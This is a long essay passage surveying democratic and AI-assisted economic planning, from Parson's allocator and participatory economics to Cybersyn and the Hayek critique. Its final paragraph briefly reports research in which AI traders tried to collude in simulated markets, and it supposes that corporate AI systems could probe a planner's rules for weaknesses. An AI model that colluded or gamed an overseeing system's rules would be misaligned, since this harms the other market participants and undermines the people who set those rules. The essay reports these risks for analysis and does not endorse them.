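Biologists can estimate how many fish the runoff kills, and the fish have a market price, but the value of a clear river to the people who walk beside it does not. Parson would have Max estimate such values from surveys and people's behaviour, and expects it to improve on today's crude methods. He also describes an alternative in which a political process sets a pollution limit and Max finds the taxes that keep pollution within it. If citizens allowed the runoff from one bag, any tax above £10 and below £15 would work. This is the clearest form of delegation, because citizens can debate the limit without calculating the tax.

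Citizens would still have to decide what the state does with the £12 it collects, because the fishery goes on losing £12 unless the state passes the money on. Max could also vary the tax from person to person, for example by charging poor buyers less. Parson warns that somebody could use the same power to penalise people for their religion or for being grumpy. Citizens would therefore need to limit what Max may take into account, as well as tell it what to aim for.

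### Four numbers for a parliament

Parson thinks Max might not need an overall definition of social welfare if it only corrected for pollution, market power and missing information. It would need one once it treated people differently because of something outside the sale, such as their wealth.

Max would first have to measure how well off each person is. Purchases are an unreliable guide, because people buy things that harm them or that they later regret. Parson suggests a personal AI assistant, Mini-Max, which would learn what its owner wants on reflection and pass on only what Max needs to know. This creates an incentive problem, since an assistant that served only its owner could get better results for them by exaggerating their needs.

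Max would then combine everyone's welfare into one total. Parson argues that in a liberal state this has to be some kind of weighted sum, and that citizens could come close to specifying it with four numbers:

- how much extra weight to give to people who are worse off;
- how much weight to give to the future compared with the present;
- how much to give up for protection against bad outcomes;
- how much material consumption matters compared with other things, such as the environment.

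Parson expects the last number to have the most influence on the size of the economy. He writes that "democracy must come in" to set these numbers, and he thinks many democratic procedures could handle such a short agenda. A parliament could write the numbers into law and revise them periodically, parties could campaign on them, or juries of randomly selected citizens could set them. He can even imagine an expert agency choosing them under broader aims set by the legislature. But he adds that the stakes are high enough to warrant scepticism about this optimism.

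Choosing a number is easier than understanding its effects. A flood barrier might cost £100 million now and prevent £1 billion of damage in a hundred years. If society discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, preventing that damage is worth about £370 million today, so Max builds the barrier. At 4 per cent it is worth only about £20 million, so Max doesn't build it. A voter who cares about her great-grandchildren might see nothing wrong with 4 per cent until somebody showed her that it would rule out the barrier.

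Citizens also can't express some choices through the four numbers. A very heavy weight on the worst-off would bring the total close to the Rawlsian measure, but no setting would make Max hold a lottery or respect people's places in a queue. Elster found institutions that use lotteries and queues, but Parson's requirement of a weighted sum rules out both before citizens vote.

Parson's greatest worry about the objective function is that a small group will capture it. Max would remove many opportunities for lobbying in individual markets but create a much larger one at the centre. In an economy of £3 trillion, somebody who diverted one pound in every ten thousand would gain £300 million a year, and the machine's apparent neutrality could hide what they had done. Limiting the political decision to four broad numbers helps, because it is hard to enrich a particular firm by changing a discount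 rate. But people could quietly influence any of the many technical steps between those numbers and the tax on a bag of fertiliser. The only safeguards Parson can offer are vigilance, transparency and procedures for people harmed by Max's decisions.

### Planning by votes and labour hours

Price Max has a predecessor in the work of the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who proposed in the 1930s that socialist planners set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when stocks piled up. In *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967 after his death, he regarded the market as an old-fashioned computing device and argued that a computer could now solve the equations for those prices in less than a second.

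Lange also thought computers could help plan long-term investment, which he believed markets did badly. Planners would choose an objective, and the computer would calculate a shadow price for each resource, which measures how much one more unit would add to that objective. Lange's example was the fastest growth in national income. The shadow prices depend on the objective, so a tonne of steel could have a very different price if planners wanted shorter working hours instead.

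In *Towards a New Socialism*, the computer scientist Cockshott and the economist Cottrell (1993) give citizens more control over that choice. They would put the largest questions to a popular vote, including the level of taxation and the shares of national income for investment, health and education. Economists would draft alternative plans, a jury drawn by lot would choose among them, and computers would work out the detail. Cockshott and Cottrell prefer lots to elections because elections favour people with money, status or education. Workers would earn credits for the hours they worked, and planners would value goods by the hours of labour needed to make them. In *Reflections on Economic Democracy*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2005) argue that direct democracy and calculation in labour time distinguish their proposals from the Soviet model.

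An economy with two products is enough to show what the computer would do. Making a tonne of steel uses 2 units of electricity, and generating a unit of electricity uses 0.1 tonnes of steel. Citizens want 80 tonnes of steel for hospitals and 100 units of electricity for their homes. If *s* is the total output of steel and *e* the total output of electricity, then:

*s* = 0.1*e* + 80

*e* = 2*s* + 100

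The answer is 112.5 tonnes of steel and 325 units of electricity, with more than two-thirds of the electricity not reaching homes. Suppose also that workers spend 4 hours on each tonne of steel and 1 hour on each unit of electricity. When the computer adds the labour that went into the inputs, the total is 7.5 hours for a tonne of steel and 1.75 hours for a unit of electricity. If voters want another 10 tonnes of steel for hospitals, they can see that it would take 75 hours of work, which could instead supply homes with about 43 more units of electricity.

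Citizens choose the ends here, the 80 and the 100, and their values have no bearing on the means, the 112.5 and the 325. Ends and means separate this clearly partly because the example takes the products and the ways of making them as given. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, points out that equations like these can't discover a new product. Planners who applied them to the economy of 2023 would at best reach 2030 with "a perfect 2023 economy". An order for 100 loaves also wouldn't guarantee good bread, because the bakery could cut corners, as the coat manager could under Quantity Max. Samothrakis treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

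### Learning from users and experiments

Samothrakis would therefore plan less. His planning institution would work alongside the market, concentrating on tools, materials and instructions that people could use in many ways, while guaranteeing basics such as food and shoes. Households and local producers would make most of the final goods. Many citizens would join by lot, and staff would come from other jobs for five to seven years, so that nobody could use the institution as a route to power. An ethics branch could veto a product.

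However, he wants feedback on quality to come from a product's users, not from votes or workers' councils. This is a sensible way to find out whether shoes fit, but it does nothing for people who live beside the shoe factory and buy their shoes elsewhere. They would have to rely on the ethics branch.

Citizens and machines may both be unable to predict what a policy will do. In *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, Naidu proposes finding out through constant experiments. He classifies ways of governing by whether they produce new data and whether citizens' feedback guides them. Evidence-based policy uses experiments but has administrators interpret the results, while deliberative democracy has public discussion but no experiments. His "democratic planning-by-learning" would combine experiments with public discussion.

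One of Naidu's examples is New York City's minimum wage for food-delivery workers. The city forced the app companies to hand over their data and used it to estimate a feasible wage. The companies responded by changing when workers could be on the apps, to reduce the time workers spent waiting for orders. A wage that rose with demand might work better, but the number of orders already depends on the price, so the city couldn't set that wage just by watching orders and would have to keep experimenting.

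Naidu believes the audience for these experiments should be the people who take part in them. Some would have to accept being in a control group and missing out on what others received, and he thinks experiments on this scale would be extremely oppressive without democratic legitimacy. He also admits that socialists interested in planning have worked much more on the economic design than on the political institutions that would direct the algorithm.

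In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Kasy (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems already in use. One of his examples is software that screens out job applicants who are likely to join a union. Even if its predictions were perfect, the applicants it rejected would have just as much reason to object, because their complaint is about its goal. Kasy wants people affected by an algorithm to have a say in what it optimises. He argues that the choice now belongs to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy.

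This principle is easier to apply to hiring software than to an economy-wide allocator, which affects everyone, but not equally. If everyone affected by the fertiliser had one vote, a town of people who occasionally walk by the river could outvote two farmers who depend on the fertiliser.

### When a goal becomes a measure

All these proposals require citizens to be able to choose a goal without also choosing the means. This is hard because a computer program can't maximise "health" until somebody specifies what to count. Suppose a health service can spend £3 million on one of three programmes.

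| Programme | Deaths prevented | Years of life gained | Quality-adjusted years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke unit | 50 | 300 | 180 |
| Newborn screening | 6 | 420 | 378 |
| Hip replacements | 0 | 0 | 600 |

A year of life counts as 1 quality-adjusted year if the person is in full health, and as less if they are ill or in pain. The hip operations score 600 because 300 patients each gain 0.2 quality-adjusted years annually for ten years. Each programme is the best on one measure, so the official who picks the measure also picks the programme, even if the public voted unanimously for "health". The last column also depends on somebody's decision that a painful hip lowers the value of a year by 0.2.

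The same is true of fairness, which for the two towns could mean either equal units or equal benefits.

Oregon ran into this problem in 1990, when a state commission ranked medical treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The commission drew on public meetings and surveyed residents about how they valued different states of health. But when a computer ranked the treatments by their benefits and costs, capping a tooth came out just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. Nobody had noticed what was wrong with the measure until the commission had the list. The commissioners abandoned that ranking, grouped the treatments into broad categories and moved many of them by hand. Federal officials rejected the revised plan in 1992, because they thought the survey undervalued the lives of disabled people, and approved another version in 1993.

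People also need to know what a goal costs before they can decide how much of it they want. Voters might agree that nobody should wait more than four weeks for an operation. Suppose the machine calculates that cutting the longest wait from twelve weeks to eight would cost £100 million, and cutting it from eight to four would cost another £900 million. Many of those voters would probably have chosen a limit of eight weeks if they had known this.

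The cheapest way to reach four weeks might also be to close small rural hospitals. Voters didn't know the hospitals were at risk, so they hadn't told the machine to keep them open. They could add a constraint afterwards, but they can't list in advance everything they would object to. The philosopher John Dewey, whose view of experiments Naidu draws on, thought that people revise their goals as they learn what the means involve. If he was right, a single vote on goals followed by a long period of automatic optimisation is a poor design.

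### How delegation could be repaired

A machine that can find the best plan for one goal can do the same for many goals, and officials could publish the results before anybody votes. Voters would see the twelve-week, eight-week and four-week plans side by side, with the cost of each and the hospitals it would close. Computers make this much easier. Soviet planners worked by hand and, as Samothrakis notes, needed months to balance a single plan, so they could hardly have given people twenty to choose from.

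Somebody would still have to decide which of the millions of possible plans to publish. If voters saw only the twelve-week and four-week plans, they couldn't choose an eight-week one. Letting any party or citizens' group use the machine to cost its own plan from the same data would partly solve this.

Regular reviews would help with measures that turn out badly. Samothrakis would have one branch of his institution constantly evaluate the others, because organisations tend to set themselves targets they can't miss. His example is a planning board that aims for 100 houses a year when it knows it could build many more. But changing a measure can hurt people who relied on the old one, so a new measure would need a notice period, like any other rule change.

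Citizens could also approve the measures. Experts might draft several definitions of health, and a jury could look at which patients would have been treated last year under each before choosing one. A large allocator might involve thousands of technical choices, too many for a jury to examine this way, so the jury could concentrate on those where a different reasonable choice would change the result. In the two-town case, experts could safely settle on any weight for B's benefits from 1 to 2.9, but citizens should decide between 2.9 and 3.1 because that choice changes the outcome.

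The machine could run these tests with little computation, but somebody independent of the planning office should choose the range of values. Otherwise, an office that wanted to keep a decision away from the jury could call 3.1 unreasonable and leave it out of the tests.

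## The case for citizens taking part in planning throughout

Juries and published menus of plans would still leave most citizens responding to options somebody else prepared. Supporters of continuing participation want people to work on the plan itself, year after year. They argue that people discover what they want, and what others would have to give up for it, only by taking part, so nobody can set goals once and leave a machine to pursue them.

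In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), Benanav, a social theorist at Cornell University, criticises schemes that require people to agree on their goals, and on how to measure and weigh them, before they choose anything. Benanav prefers procedures that let people's values "evolve in and through the structured decisions that they make".

Suppose a neighbourhood wants strawberries in January. Residents may want them less once they learn that growers would have to work nights in heated greenhouses. The growers may never have considered accepting night work in return for a longer summer holiday. A poll taken beforehand would record wishes that both groups might later change. Defenders of delegation can reply that a machine could inform the residents by publishing the night shifts alongside the plan. But this wouldn't produce the growers' offer about the holiday, because the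 growers hadn't thought of it yet.

### Planning by rounds of proposals

The most detailed scheme of this kind is participatory economics, which the writer Michael Albert and the economist Robin Hahnel set out in 1991. Workers run each workplace through a council, and residents form a consumers' council in each neighbourhood. As Hahnel explains in New Politics, pay depends on effort and sacrifice, which co-workers judge, and people who can't work receive allowances. There is no central planning authority and no market. Instead, the councils agree on a plan every year. Dapprich (2024), in *Democratic Theory and Economic Planning*, describes the procedure, which has four steps:

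1. An Iteration Facilitation Board announces an indicative price for each kind of good, resource and labour. The price is an estimate of opportunity cost, meaning what society gives up by using something here and not elsewhere.
2. Consumers' councils propose what their members will consume, and workers' councils propose what they will produce.
3. The board adds up the proposals. It raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.
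4. The councils revise their proposals at the new prices, and the board adjusts again, until supply and demand match.

For example, at a price of *p* credits per chair, consumers' councils together request 160 − 4*p* thousand chairs, and workers' councils offer 40 + 6*p* thousand. The board sees only these proposals, not the formulas behind them. It starts at 10 credits and raises the price by 1 credit for every 20,000 chairs of shortage.

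| Round | Price | Chairs requested | Chairs offered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 11 | 116,000 | 106,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 11.50 | 114,000 | 109,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 11.75 | 113,000 | 110,500 | 2,500 |

The shortage halves each time, and the price approaches 12 credits, where requests and offers are both 112,000.

Schlichter (2024) explains in *Planning for Degrowth* that a workers' proposal normally passes if its benefit to society is at least equal to its cost. A workshop that uses 11 credits of wood, labour and other resources per chair would fail this test at a price of 10 credits but pass at 12. Workers' councils therefore offer more chairs at a higher price to meet the test, not to make a profit. The rule also discourages a workshop from understating what it can make to get an easy year, because proposing less output for the same resources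 could cause its proposal to fail. Households' requests pass automatically if they stay within their income.

Consumers request 8,000 fewer chairs at the last price than at the first because they have learned that chairs cost more than the board first estimated. In a market, many of those who dropped out would be poor. In this system incomes differ mainly by effort, so those who drop out are more likely to be people who didn't want a chair very much.

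### What a machine could do

Dapprich reports that Hahnel accepts that an algorithm could replace the board's staff, because he regards their role as "perfunctory". But even the size of a price change matters. If the board added 4 credits for every 20,000 missing chairs, the price would rise from 10 to 14 and create a surplus of 20,000. The board would then cut the price back to 10, and the cycle would repeat. Software could choose a better size for each price change, check every proposal against the benefit test and show councils the likely effect of a revision.

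With good records from earlier years, the software could also estimate both formulas and start at 12, which would save several rounds. The councils would still decide what to request, what to make, how to make it and how many hours to work. But if the software also used past behaviour to write the proposals, it would miss anything people had changed their minds about. If carpenters had decided to work shorter hours this year, their proposal would still list last year's output. A forecast is a useful first draft if the council can easily reject it.

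No country has tried this procedure, so Hahnel relies on a computer simulation. He and his colleagues ran 40 experiments with 30,000 workers' councils, 30,000 consumers' councils and 100 products. The councils needed 6.5 rounds on average to reach a feasible plan, and never more than 9. The result is encouraging evidence that prices can settle quickly, but the simulation didn't include meetings, arguments or the work of persuading people to attend.

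A hundred products is also very few. Hahnel replies that the annual plan needs only broad categories, such as shoes, and that producers can work out sizes and colours during the year from what people buy. The economist Daniel Saros, whose work Schlichter summarises, still doubted that councils could pass on so much information quickly enough. In Saros's own scheme, people rank their needs in an online catalogue. Producers receive points according to the need for their products and use the points to obtain materials. People get a bonus if they later buy what they registered, which gives them a reason to be truthful. This would take fewer meetings, but residents could order strawberries without having to discuss the night shifts with anyone.

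### Bargaining over investment

The economists Pat Devine and Fikret Adaman would have the residents and the growers negotiate with each other. In their model, negotiated coordination, representatives of the groups that a decision affects bargain over it. Tremblay-Pepin explains in *Five criteria to evaluate Democratic Economic Planning models* that people would still buy goods in shops, but at prices based on production costs. If chairs sold out, the shop couldn't charge more for them, and workshops would make more with the equipment they had.

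Building a new workshop would be a political decision. A national planning commission would draw up an investment plan, and an elected assembly would adopt it. Within each industry, a negotiated coordination body would then choose which production units to invest in, using financial returns and other information.

Suppose a workshop would earn 8 per cent a year in one town and 6 per cent in another, where the main employer has just closed. A computer can calculate both returns, but the representatives can decide that the jobs are worth giving up two percentage points of return, or the richer town might agree to give up the workshop in return for the next investment. Albert and Hahnel's price rounds could take the closure into account only if somebody first put a price on it.

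Hahnel objects to planning through representatives for several reasons. Only the few people who attend the meetings benefit from the discussion, and they must then explain it to everyone else. They also decide what other people will do, while ordinary workers never draft a proposal for their own workplace. He also doubts that such meetings can produce reliable cost estimates, which people need to compare plans.

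Tremblay-Pepin points out that Albert and Hahnel's original scheme let people take part as workers or consumers, but gave them nowhere to debate the direction of society as citizens. A person could ask for a chair or offer to make one, but couldn't propose that the country use less wood. Hahnel now wants the national legislature or a referendum to approve investment and long-term development plans, which brings his scheme closer to Devine and Adaman's.

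### Choices that an algorithm can't settle

Benanav doubts that bargaining will produce agreement. In an essay for Logic Mag, he argues for participation because planning would stay political however powerful the algorithm. People have goals, such as fairness, good work and sustainability, that he says no single unit can measure. He draws on the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who proposed in 1925 that experts reduce the countless possible plans to a few examples and the public choose between them. Benanav would use algorithms to discard the clearly inferior options and agreed procedures, which he calls protocols, to choose among the rest.

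Suppose a housing board has received three proposals, each costing £100 million.

| Proposal | Homes | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|
| New estate | 400 | 20,000 tonnes |
| Converted offices | 300 | 5,000 tonnes |
| Estate on marshland | 350 | 25,000 tonnes |

An algorithm can reject the marshland estate, which provides fewer homes than the new estate and emits more carbon. The new estate provides 100 more homes than the remaining option but emits 15,000 more tonnes, so the algorithm can't choose between them unless somebody says whether an extra home is worth 150 tonnes of carbon. Supporters of delegation would ask citizens in advance how much carbon they would accept for each extra home. Benanav thinks that people form a view by facing actual choices, and that two members can vote for the same project for completely different reasons.

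Benanav would set aside a fixed share of society's resources for investment, perhaps 20 per cent, and divide it among about twenty boards for fields such as energy, healthcare and education. Workers, users and community members would elect the boards, perhaps alongside technical experts, and firms would submit proposals. Members would vote on which projects to fund within the board's budget, with a way to veto projects that violate important values. Firms couldn't bypass the boards by financing themselves, Benanav explains in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, because they would trade in points that they couldn't save for future investment or turn into personal income. People would use separate credits for consumption. In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) proposes introducing this system through a series of reforms, without abolishing markets.

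Benanav admits that the boards' decisions would be somewhat incoherent and calls this a virtue, because it lets society move forward without agreement. But it can also lead to worse results. Suppose the board chooses the new estate, accepting 150 tonnes of carbon per extra home, and the next year rejects a project that would have added 100 homes at 100 tonnes each. The opposite choices would have provided as many homes with 5,000 tonnes less carbon. An algorithm could flag this before the vote. Members might have a good reason for the difference, but they should know about it.

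Another criticism concerns the idea that people form their values by making decisions. The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* objects that Benanav divides the work too neatly between investment boards, which allocate resources, and a "Free Sector" of associations, which develops new values. If most new values came from the associations, the boards would mainly apply them, and the case for participation would be weaker. Benanav's 2025 talk gives the boards a larger part in forming values, but he hasn't tested whether board members would change their minds.

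### AI as a source of information

Schlichter thinks AI can find good solutions to complex allocation problems and predict demand, but can't supply all the knowledge planners need. Soviet managers reported false figures because they feared punishment and had bad incentives, and a better computer would have processed those figures faster without correcting them. Schlichter therefore wants public digital platforms where people can register their needs and correct the plan, with strong privacy protection and open algorithms. Citizens' councils would still debate the larger aims.

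Schaupp (2023), in *Democratising the forces of re/production*, wants AI to become a "sensing apparatus" that shows the ecological effects of each plan while people are still discussing it. His model is climate science, which combines measurements from all over the world into projections that no local council could make. Citizens would use the projections to set their own limits on production rather than simply accept limits set by scientists.

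Schaupp doesn't expect the measurements to be neutral. Workers already manipulate or sabotage the algorithms that manage them, for instance to slow the pace of work, and he sees no reason why they would stop if the algorithms served a democratic plan. People would also argue about what to measure. Schaupp cites an estimate that care makes up 64 per cent of all work in Germany and that most of it is unpaid. If a plan counted only paid work, closing a nursery could look like a gain in efficiency, although parents would be doing the same work at home unpaid.

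### Sharing the proceeds of AI

Citizens could take part in planning without planning the whole economy. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes an AI dividend, a share of the productivity gains from AI. AI companies and the industries that AI transforms would fund it. The public would decide how to spend it through participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects to fund with part of a public budget.

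One Project, which campaigns for economic democracy, says more than 10,000 cities have run participatory budgets and Porto Alegre in Brazil allocated up to $160 million in one year. It also cites Alaska's oil fund as proof that people will defend a public share of wealth once they have it. But Alaska pays its dividend to individual residents, so the fund's popularity is weak evidence that people would defend money they had to allocate together.

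The dividend would also come after the main economic decisions. Residents could vote to spend the proceeds of an automated warehouse on a playground, but the vote wouldn't give them control over the warehouse's hours or traffic. One Project has separate proposals for that kind of control, including public ownership of a governing share in large AI companies and citizens' assemblies that set rules for AI. Without these measures, residents might be reluctant to support strict rules for the companies that funded their playgrounds.

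### Cybersyn and Cyberfolk

Chile began building a computer system for a planned economy in 1971, under its elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. His government was nationalising major industries and needed a way to coordinate them. It hired Stafford Beer, a British expert in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Schlichter bases his account on the historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

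The project, Cybersyn, linked factories to Santiago, the capital, through a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages. Factories reported a few important production figures, and a single mainframe computer processed them. Beer wanted factories to solve their own problems. If a figure looked wrong, the people nearest the problem would have a fixed time to deal with it, and a higher level would step in only if they failed. Officials would view the figures on screens in an operations room in Santiago and discuss what to do.

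Much of this remained unfinished. Engineers built a prototype of the operations room and a simple economic model, but the government never ran the economy with them. The telex network was the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike in 1972, officials used it to find shortages and direct the remaining trucks. In September 1973 a military coup overthrew Allende and ended the project.

Beer's design gave workers a larger role than they had in practice. He wanted them to help build the models of their own factories, because they knew the production process best. Medina found that engineers usually worked with managers and technical staff, and that ordinary workers had little influence on the models. Cybersyn gave factories some autonomy, but that autonomy didn't necessarily extend to their workers. Medina also warned that a government could have used the same system for control from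 above.

In a plan called Cyberfolk, Beer proposed giving households a meter with a dial, which people could turn to show how satisfied they were, for example while a minister was speaking on television. A screen would show the combined reading to the minister and the public at the same time. Beer had a few prototypes made and tried them with small groups, according to Medina, but the government never put the meters into homes.

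Even a working Cyberfolk would have allowed citizens only to inform their government. A falling dial would have shown a minister that people disliked a plan for rationing meat, but not whether they wanted larger rations, a fairer system or a different minister. Today software could collect and summarise written reasons from millions of people, but the government would still choose which plan to broadcast.

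### Time, meetings and confident people

Oscar Wilde supposedly complained that socialism would take up too many evenings. If councils needed seven rounds to settle the annual plan, and each round took a two-hour meeting at work and another in the neighbourhood, everyone would spend 28 hours a year on that plan alone. That is tolerable for many people but hard for single parents or people who work nights. If they stayed away, the plan would reflect the wishes of people with free evenings.

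Hahnel replies that his councils would discuss only what their own members want to do, and could fit the planning rounds into December. They would rarely defend their plans in meetings with other councils, because the cost estimates would show whether a proposal was reasonable. Software could reduce the number of rounds, and society could count meetings as paid working time. This makes the time needed for the annual plan manageable, though councils would still have to run workplaces and discuss long-term investment.

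Lack of confidence may be a harder problem than lack of time. Hahnel takes seriously the economist Nancy Folbre's warning that democratic planning could become a "dictatorship of the sociable". In his scheme, people with good arguments but little charm could at least point to the published costs. Albert and Hahnel would also give everyone a mix of routine and responsible work, so that managers and professionals didn't gain all the knowledge and public-speaking experience. Schlichter notes that this could waste some people's training, for example if surgeons spent part of the week cleaning wards.

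The problem could get worse if pay depends on co-workers' judgments of how hard somebody has worked, because an unpopular person might then lose income as well as losing arguments. Schlichter expects disputes because nobody can measure effort objectively. Secret ballots and an outside appeal would help, but the scheme still gives colleagues power over one another's pay, which most don't have now.

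### Voting on plans or on procedures

Dapprich objects to this power on democratic grounds. He imagines a workers' council of ten voting to make one of its members redundant. Nine workers each gain 1 from the decision and the tenth loses 30, so the proposal passes nine to one even though the total loss is far greater than the total gain. Hahnel himself says that people should have influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, but a simple majority vote gives each worker an equal say.

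Dapprich concludes that citizens should vote on the general procedures for making a plan and leave the plan itself to those procedures. A worker who might lose her job one day has a reason to support a fair redundancy rule, even if she would gain from a colleague's dismissal today. He also argues that planners can learn what people want from surveys, purchases and job choices, without giving councils power over the result. An algorithm could then carry out the procedure with little discretion. In terms of the Democracy Levels, citizens would focus mainly on metagovernance.

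His criticism of workplace votes is persuasive, but councils could address some of the problems he raises. They choose their own voting methods, so they could require the consent of anyone whose job was at risk, or send such cases to an independent panel. Neighbours are less of a threat, since a household's requests are approved automatically if they fit within its income, and Dapprich agrees that neighbourhood councils have little to vote on.

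General rules also don't always make people impartial. Miners in a declining coalfield know which redundancy rule would hurt them. And purchases reveal only some preferences. A person who buys a chair for 12 credits shows that she wants it at that price, but not that she would like the workshop to stop using tropical wood. She needs a way to propose that, through either a council or the general vote that Dapprich prefers.

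### Experts and the numbers they supply

Councils would rely on economists for many of the figures they used. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin argued in *Economic Expertise in Postcapitalist Democratic Economic Planning* (2025) that this reliance could create a new elite even if the experts only advised. They call their analysis speculative because no such economy exists.

Suppose a workshop's chairs would bring benefits worth 104 credits and use 100 credits of labour and materials. The economists must add the cost of the pollution the workshop puts into a river. If they estimate it at 3 credits, the total cost is 103 and the proposal passes. If they estimate it at 5, the total is 105 and it fails. An economist who wanted to help a rival workshop could choose 5 and defend it with a respectable method, and few council members would be able to detect the bias.

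Russell and Tremblay-Pepin doubt the usual safeguards would be enough. Economists could publish every assumption, but there would be too many for anyone to check. Overseers could learn to check them, but that might take as long as becoming an economist. Rival economists could debate the estimate, but the winner might simply be better at hiding weaknesses in an analysis. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin think oversight reduces the danger without removing it, and they want people to treat every economic analysis as partial and open to dispute.

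That attitude is sensible, but the council can't use it to determine whether the right number is 3 or 5. As with the weights in the two-town case, members could concentrate on the estimates that change the decision. Here, that means asking whether the damage is above or below 4.

If the council still gets the number wrong, the workshop can appeal, pay for its own test of the river and submit the proposal again the following December.

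## The case against a single allocator

Most of the schemes so far produce one plan or one set of rules for a whole economy, and their supporters disagree about who should control it. Opponents of a single allocator think nobody should have that control. They would let firms, households, charities and local bodies make their own plans, and would rely mainly on prices to coordinate them.

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that all economic activity involves planning, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately. He dismissed the middle option, letting each organised industry plan for itself, as monopoly. Devine and Adaman's industry bodies are open to the same objection, although they would include customers and neighbours whom a cartel would leave out.

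### Prices for things nobody sells

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the socialist calculation debate, which Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) trace over a century. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he imagined a state that owned every mine, factory and machine. People could still swap consumer goods. If smokers regularly exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, officials would learn how people valued one against the other. But nobody would buy or sell a blast furnace, so it would have no price, and officials couldn't tell whether a project was worth the resources it used.

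Suppose engineers offer two designs for a bridge. One needs 100 tonnes of steel and 2,000 hours of work, and the other needs 60 tonnes and 3,000 hours. The second design saves 40 tonnes but takes 1,000 more hours, so it is better if a tonne of steel is worth more than 25 hours of work. In the two-product economy that illustrated Cockshott and Cottrell's labour accounting, a tonne took only 7.5 hours to make, which favours the first design. But if the steelworks are at full capacity, the steel has to come from another project, perhaps a hospital whose builders would work 40 extra hours to keep each tonne, so the second design is better. In a market, the hospital's builders would bid up the price of steel, and the bridge engineers would see the higher price.

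Mises considered it "of subsidiary importance" how the planning body would represent the will of the community. If he was right, even a perfectly democratic planning body wouldn't know which projects to build.

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that a planner could in theory solve equations for the missing prices, but he thought nobody could do it in practice. Lange designed his system of trial and error to avoid these equations. Computers have since weakened Barone's objection, and a program with information about what the hospital's builders would do could calculate a shadow price of 40 hours for the steel. Mises therefore went too far if he meant that nobody could calculate without a market, but getting that information is harder than doing the calculation.

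### Local knowledge

Hayek based his argument on this difficulty. He pointed to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Officials who compile statistics have to lump together things that differ in quality or location, and a decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes, the price rises and users economise, although hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce. Suppose three factories use 10 tonnes each and the supply falls from 30 tonnes to 20. Switching to another metal would cost the first factory an extra £2,000 a tonne, the second £5,000 and the third £9,000. Only their managers know these figures. As the price rises, the first factory switches, at a total cost of £20,000. An official who cut each factory's supply by a third would impose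 costs of about £53,000. If the official asked the managers about their costs instead, each would have a reason to exaggerate.

Lange's planning board could get the same result by trial and error if managers tried to keep their costs down. Hayek doubted that they would. According to the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the heads of state enterprises. He also thought an army of controllers would have to check their calculations, including whether they had overlooked a cheaper method. This resembles Parson's problem with the coat manager, and it concerns incentives more than computing.

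### What better computers could supply

AI helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

| What a planner lacks | What more data and computing could do |
|---|---|
| Answers to millions of equations | Find them for a known list of products |
| Facts that somebody could record, such as a half-empty ship | Collect many of them as they change |
| Facts that people have reason to misreport | Detect some false reports until people adapt |
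| Skills and tastes that people can't put into words | Infer some from behaviour, if people have real choices |
| The value of things nobody has tried | Make better guesses, which somebody still has to test |

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make a similar distinction. They accept that computers can help to combine information without a market, but they doubt that AI could replace the market's role in drawing it out. Much of what matters is tacit knowledge, which people can't explain but reveal when they choose between real products at real prices. On a stronger version of this view, the information doesn't exist until they choose.

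Hayek later extended the argument from the use of existing knowledge to the discovery of new knowledge. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he treated competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He conceded that competition would be wasteful if somebody already knew everything economists call data. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) separates the claim that markets use knowledge scattered through society from the claim that they create more of it.

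An inventor whom nineteen lenders turn down can still ask a twentieth. If each lender has a 10 per cent chance of recognising a strange but good idea, and they judge independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty will back it. A single allocator three times as likely as any one lender to recognise the idea would still miss it 70 per cent of the time. The lenders would also back more bad ideas, but at their own expense. A planner could copy this arrangement by giving twenty separate teams money to lend, as long as it let the teams disagree with the planner and stopped funding those that kept failing. The market would lose much of its advantage if all twenty lenders relied on the same AI model to assess applications.

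An article at Human Progress, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, uses these ideas against Parson, Samothrakis and Schlichter. It argues that AI has data only about the past, while entrepreneurs act on guesses about the future and lose money if they guess wrong. A simulated market has no such losses, so it can't reveal what people really value. The article also argues that planning would make its own data less reliable, because businesses that feared seizure would stop investing and consumers would hoard.

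The criticism applies to Parson's Quantity Max and Price Max, but much less to his preferred Pigovian Max, which keeps bargaining between buyers and sellers. Samothrakis also keeps a market. Entrepreneurs, too, have only past data, but their advantage is that many of them make different guesses and bear the losses from their own mistakes.

Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, think a planning AI would have to track the thoughts of everyone in the economy and predict other AI systems that were trying to predict it. Tracking everyone's thoughts is too strict a requirement, since a shop can set a good price for bread without knowing what its customers are thinking. Their warning about other AI systems is more useful. If companies used AI to negotiate with the planner, those systems could constantly test its rules for weaknesses. But Robson and Tosi also cite research in which AI traders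 tried to collude in simulated stock markets, so strategic behavior by AI systems is a problem for markets too.

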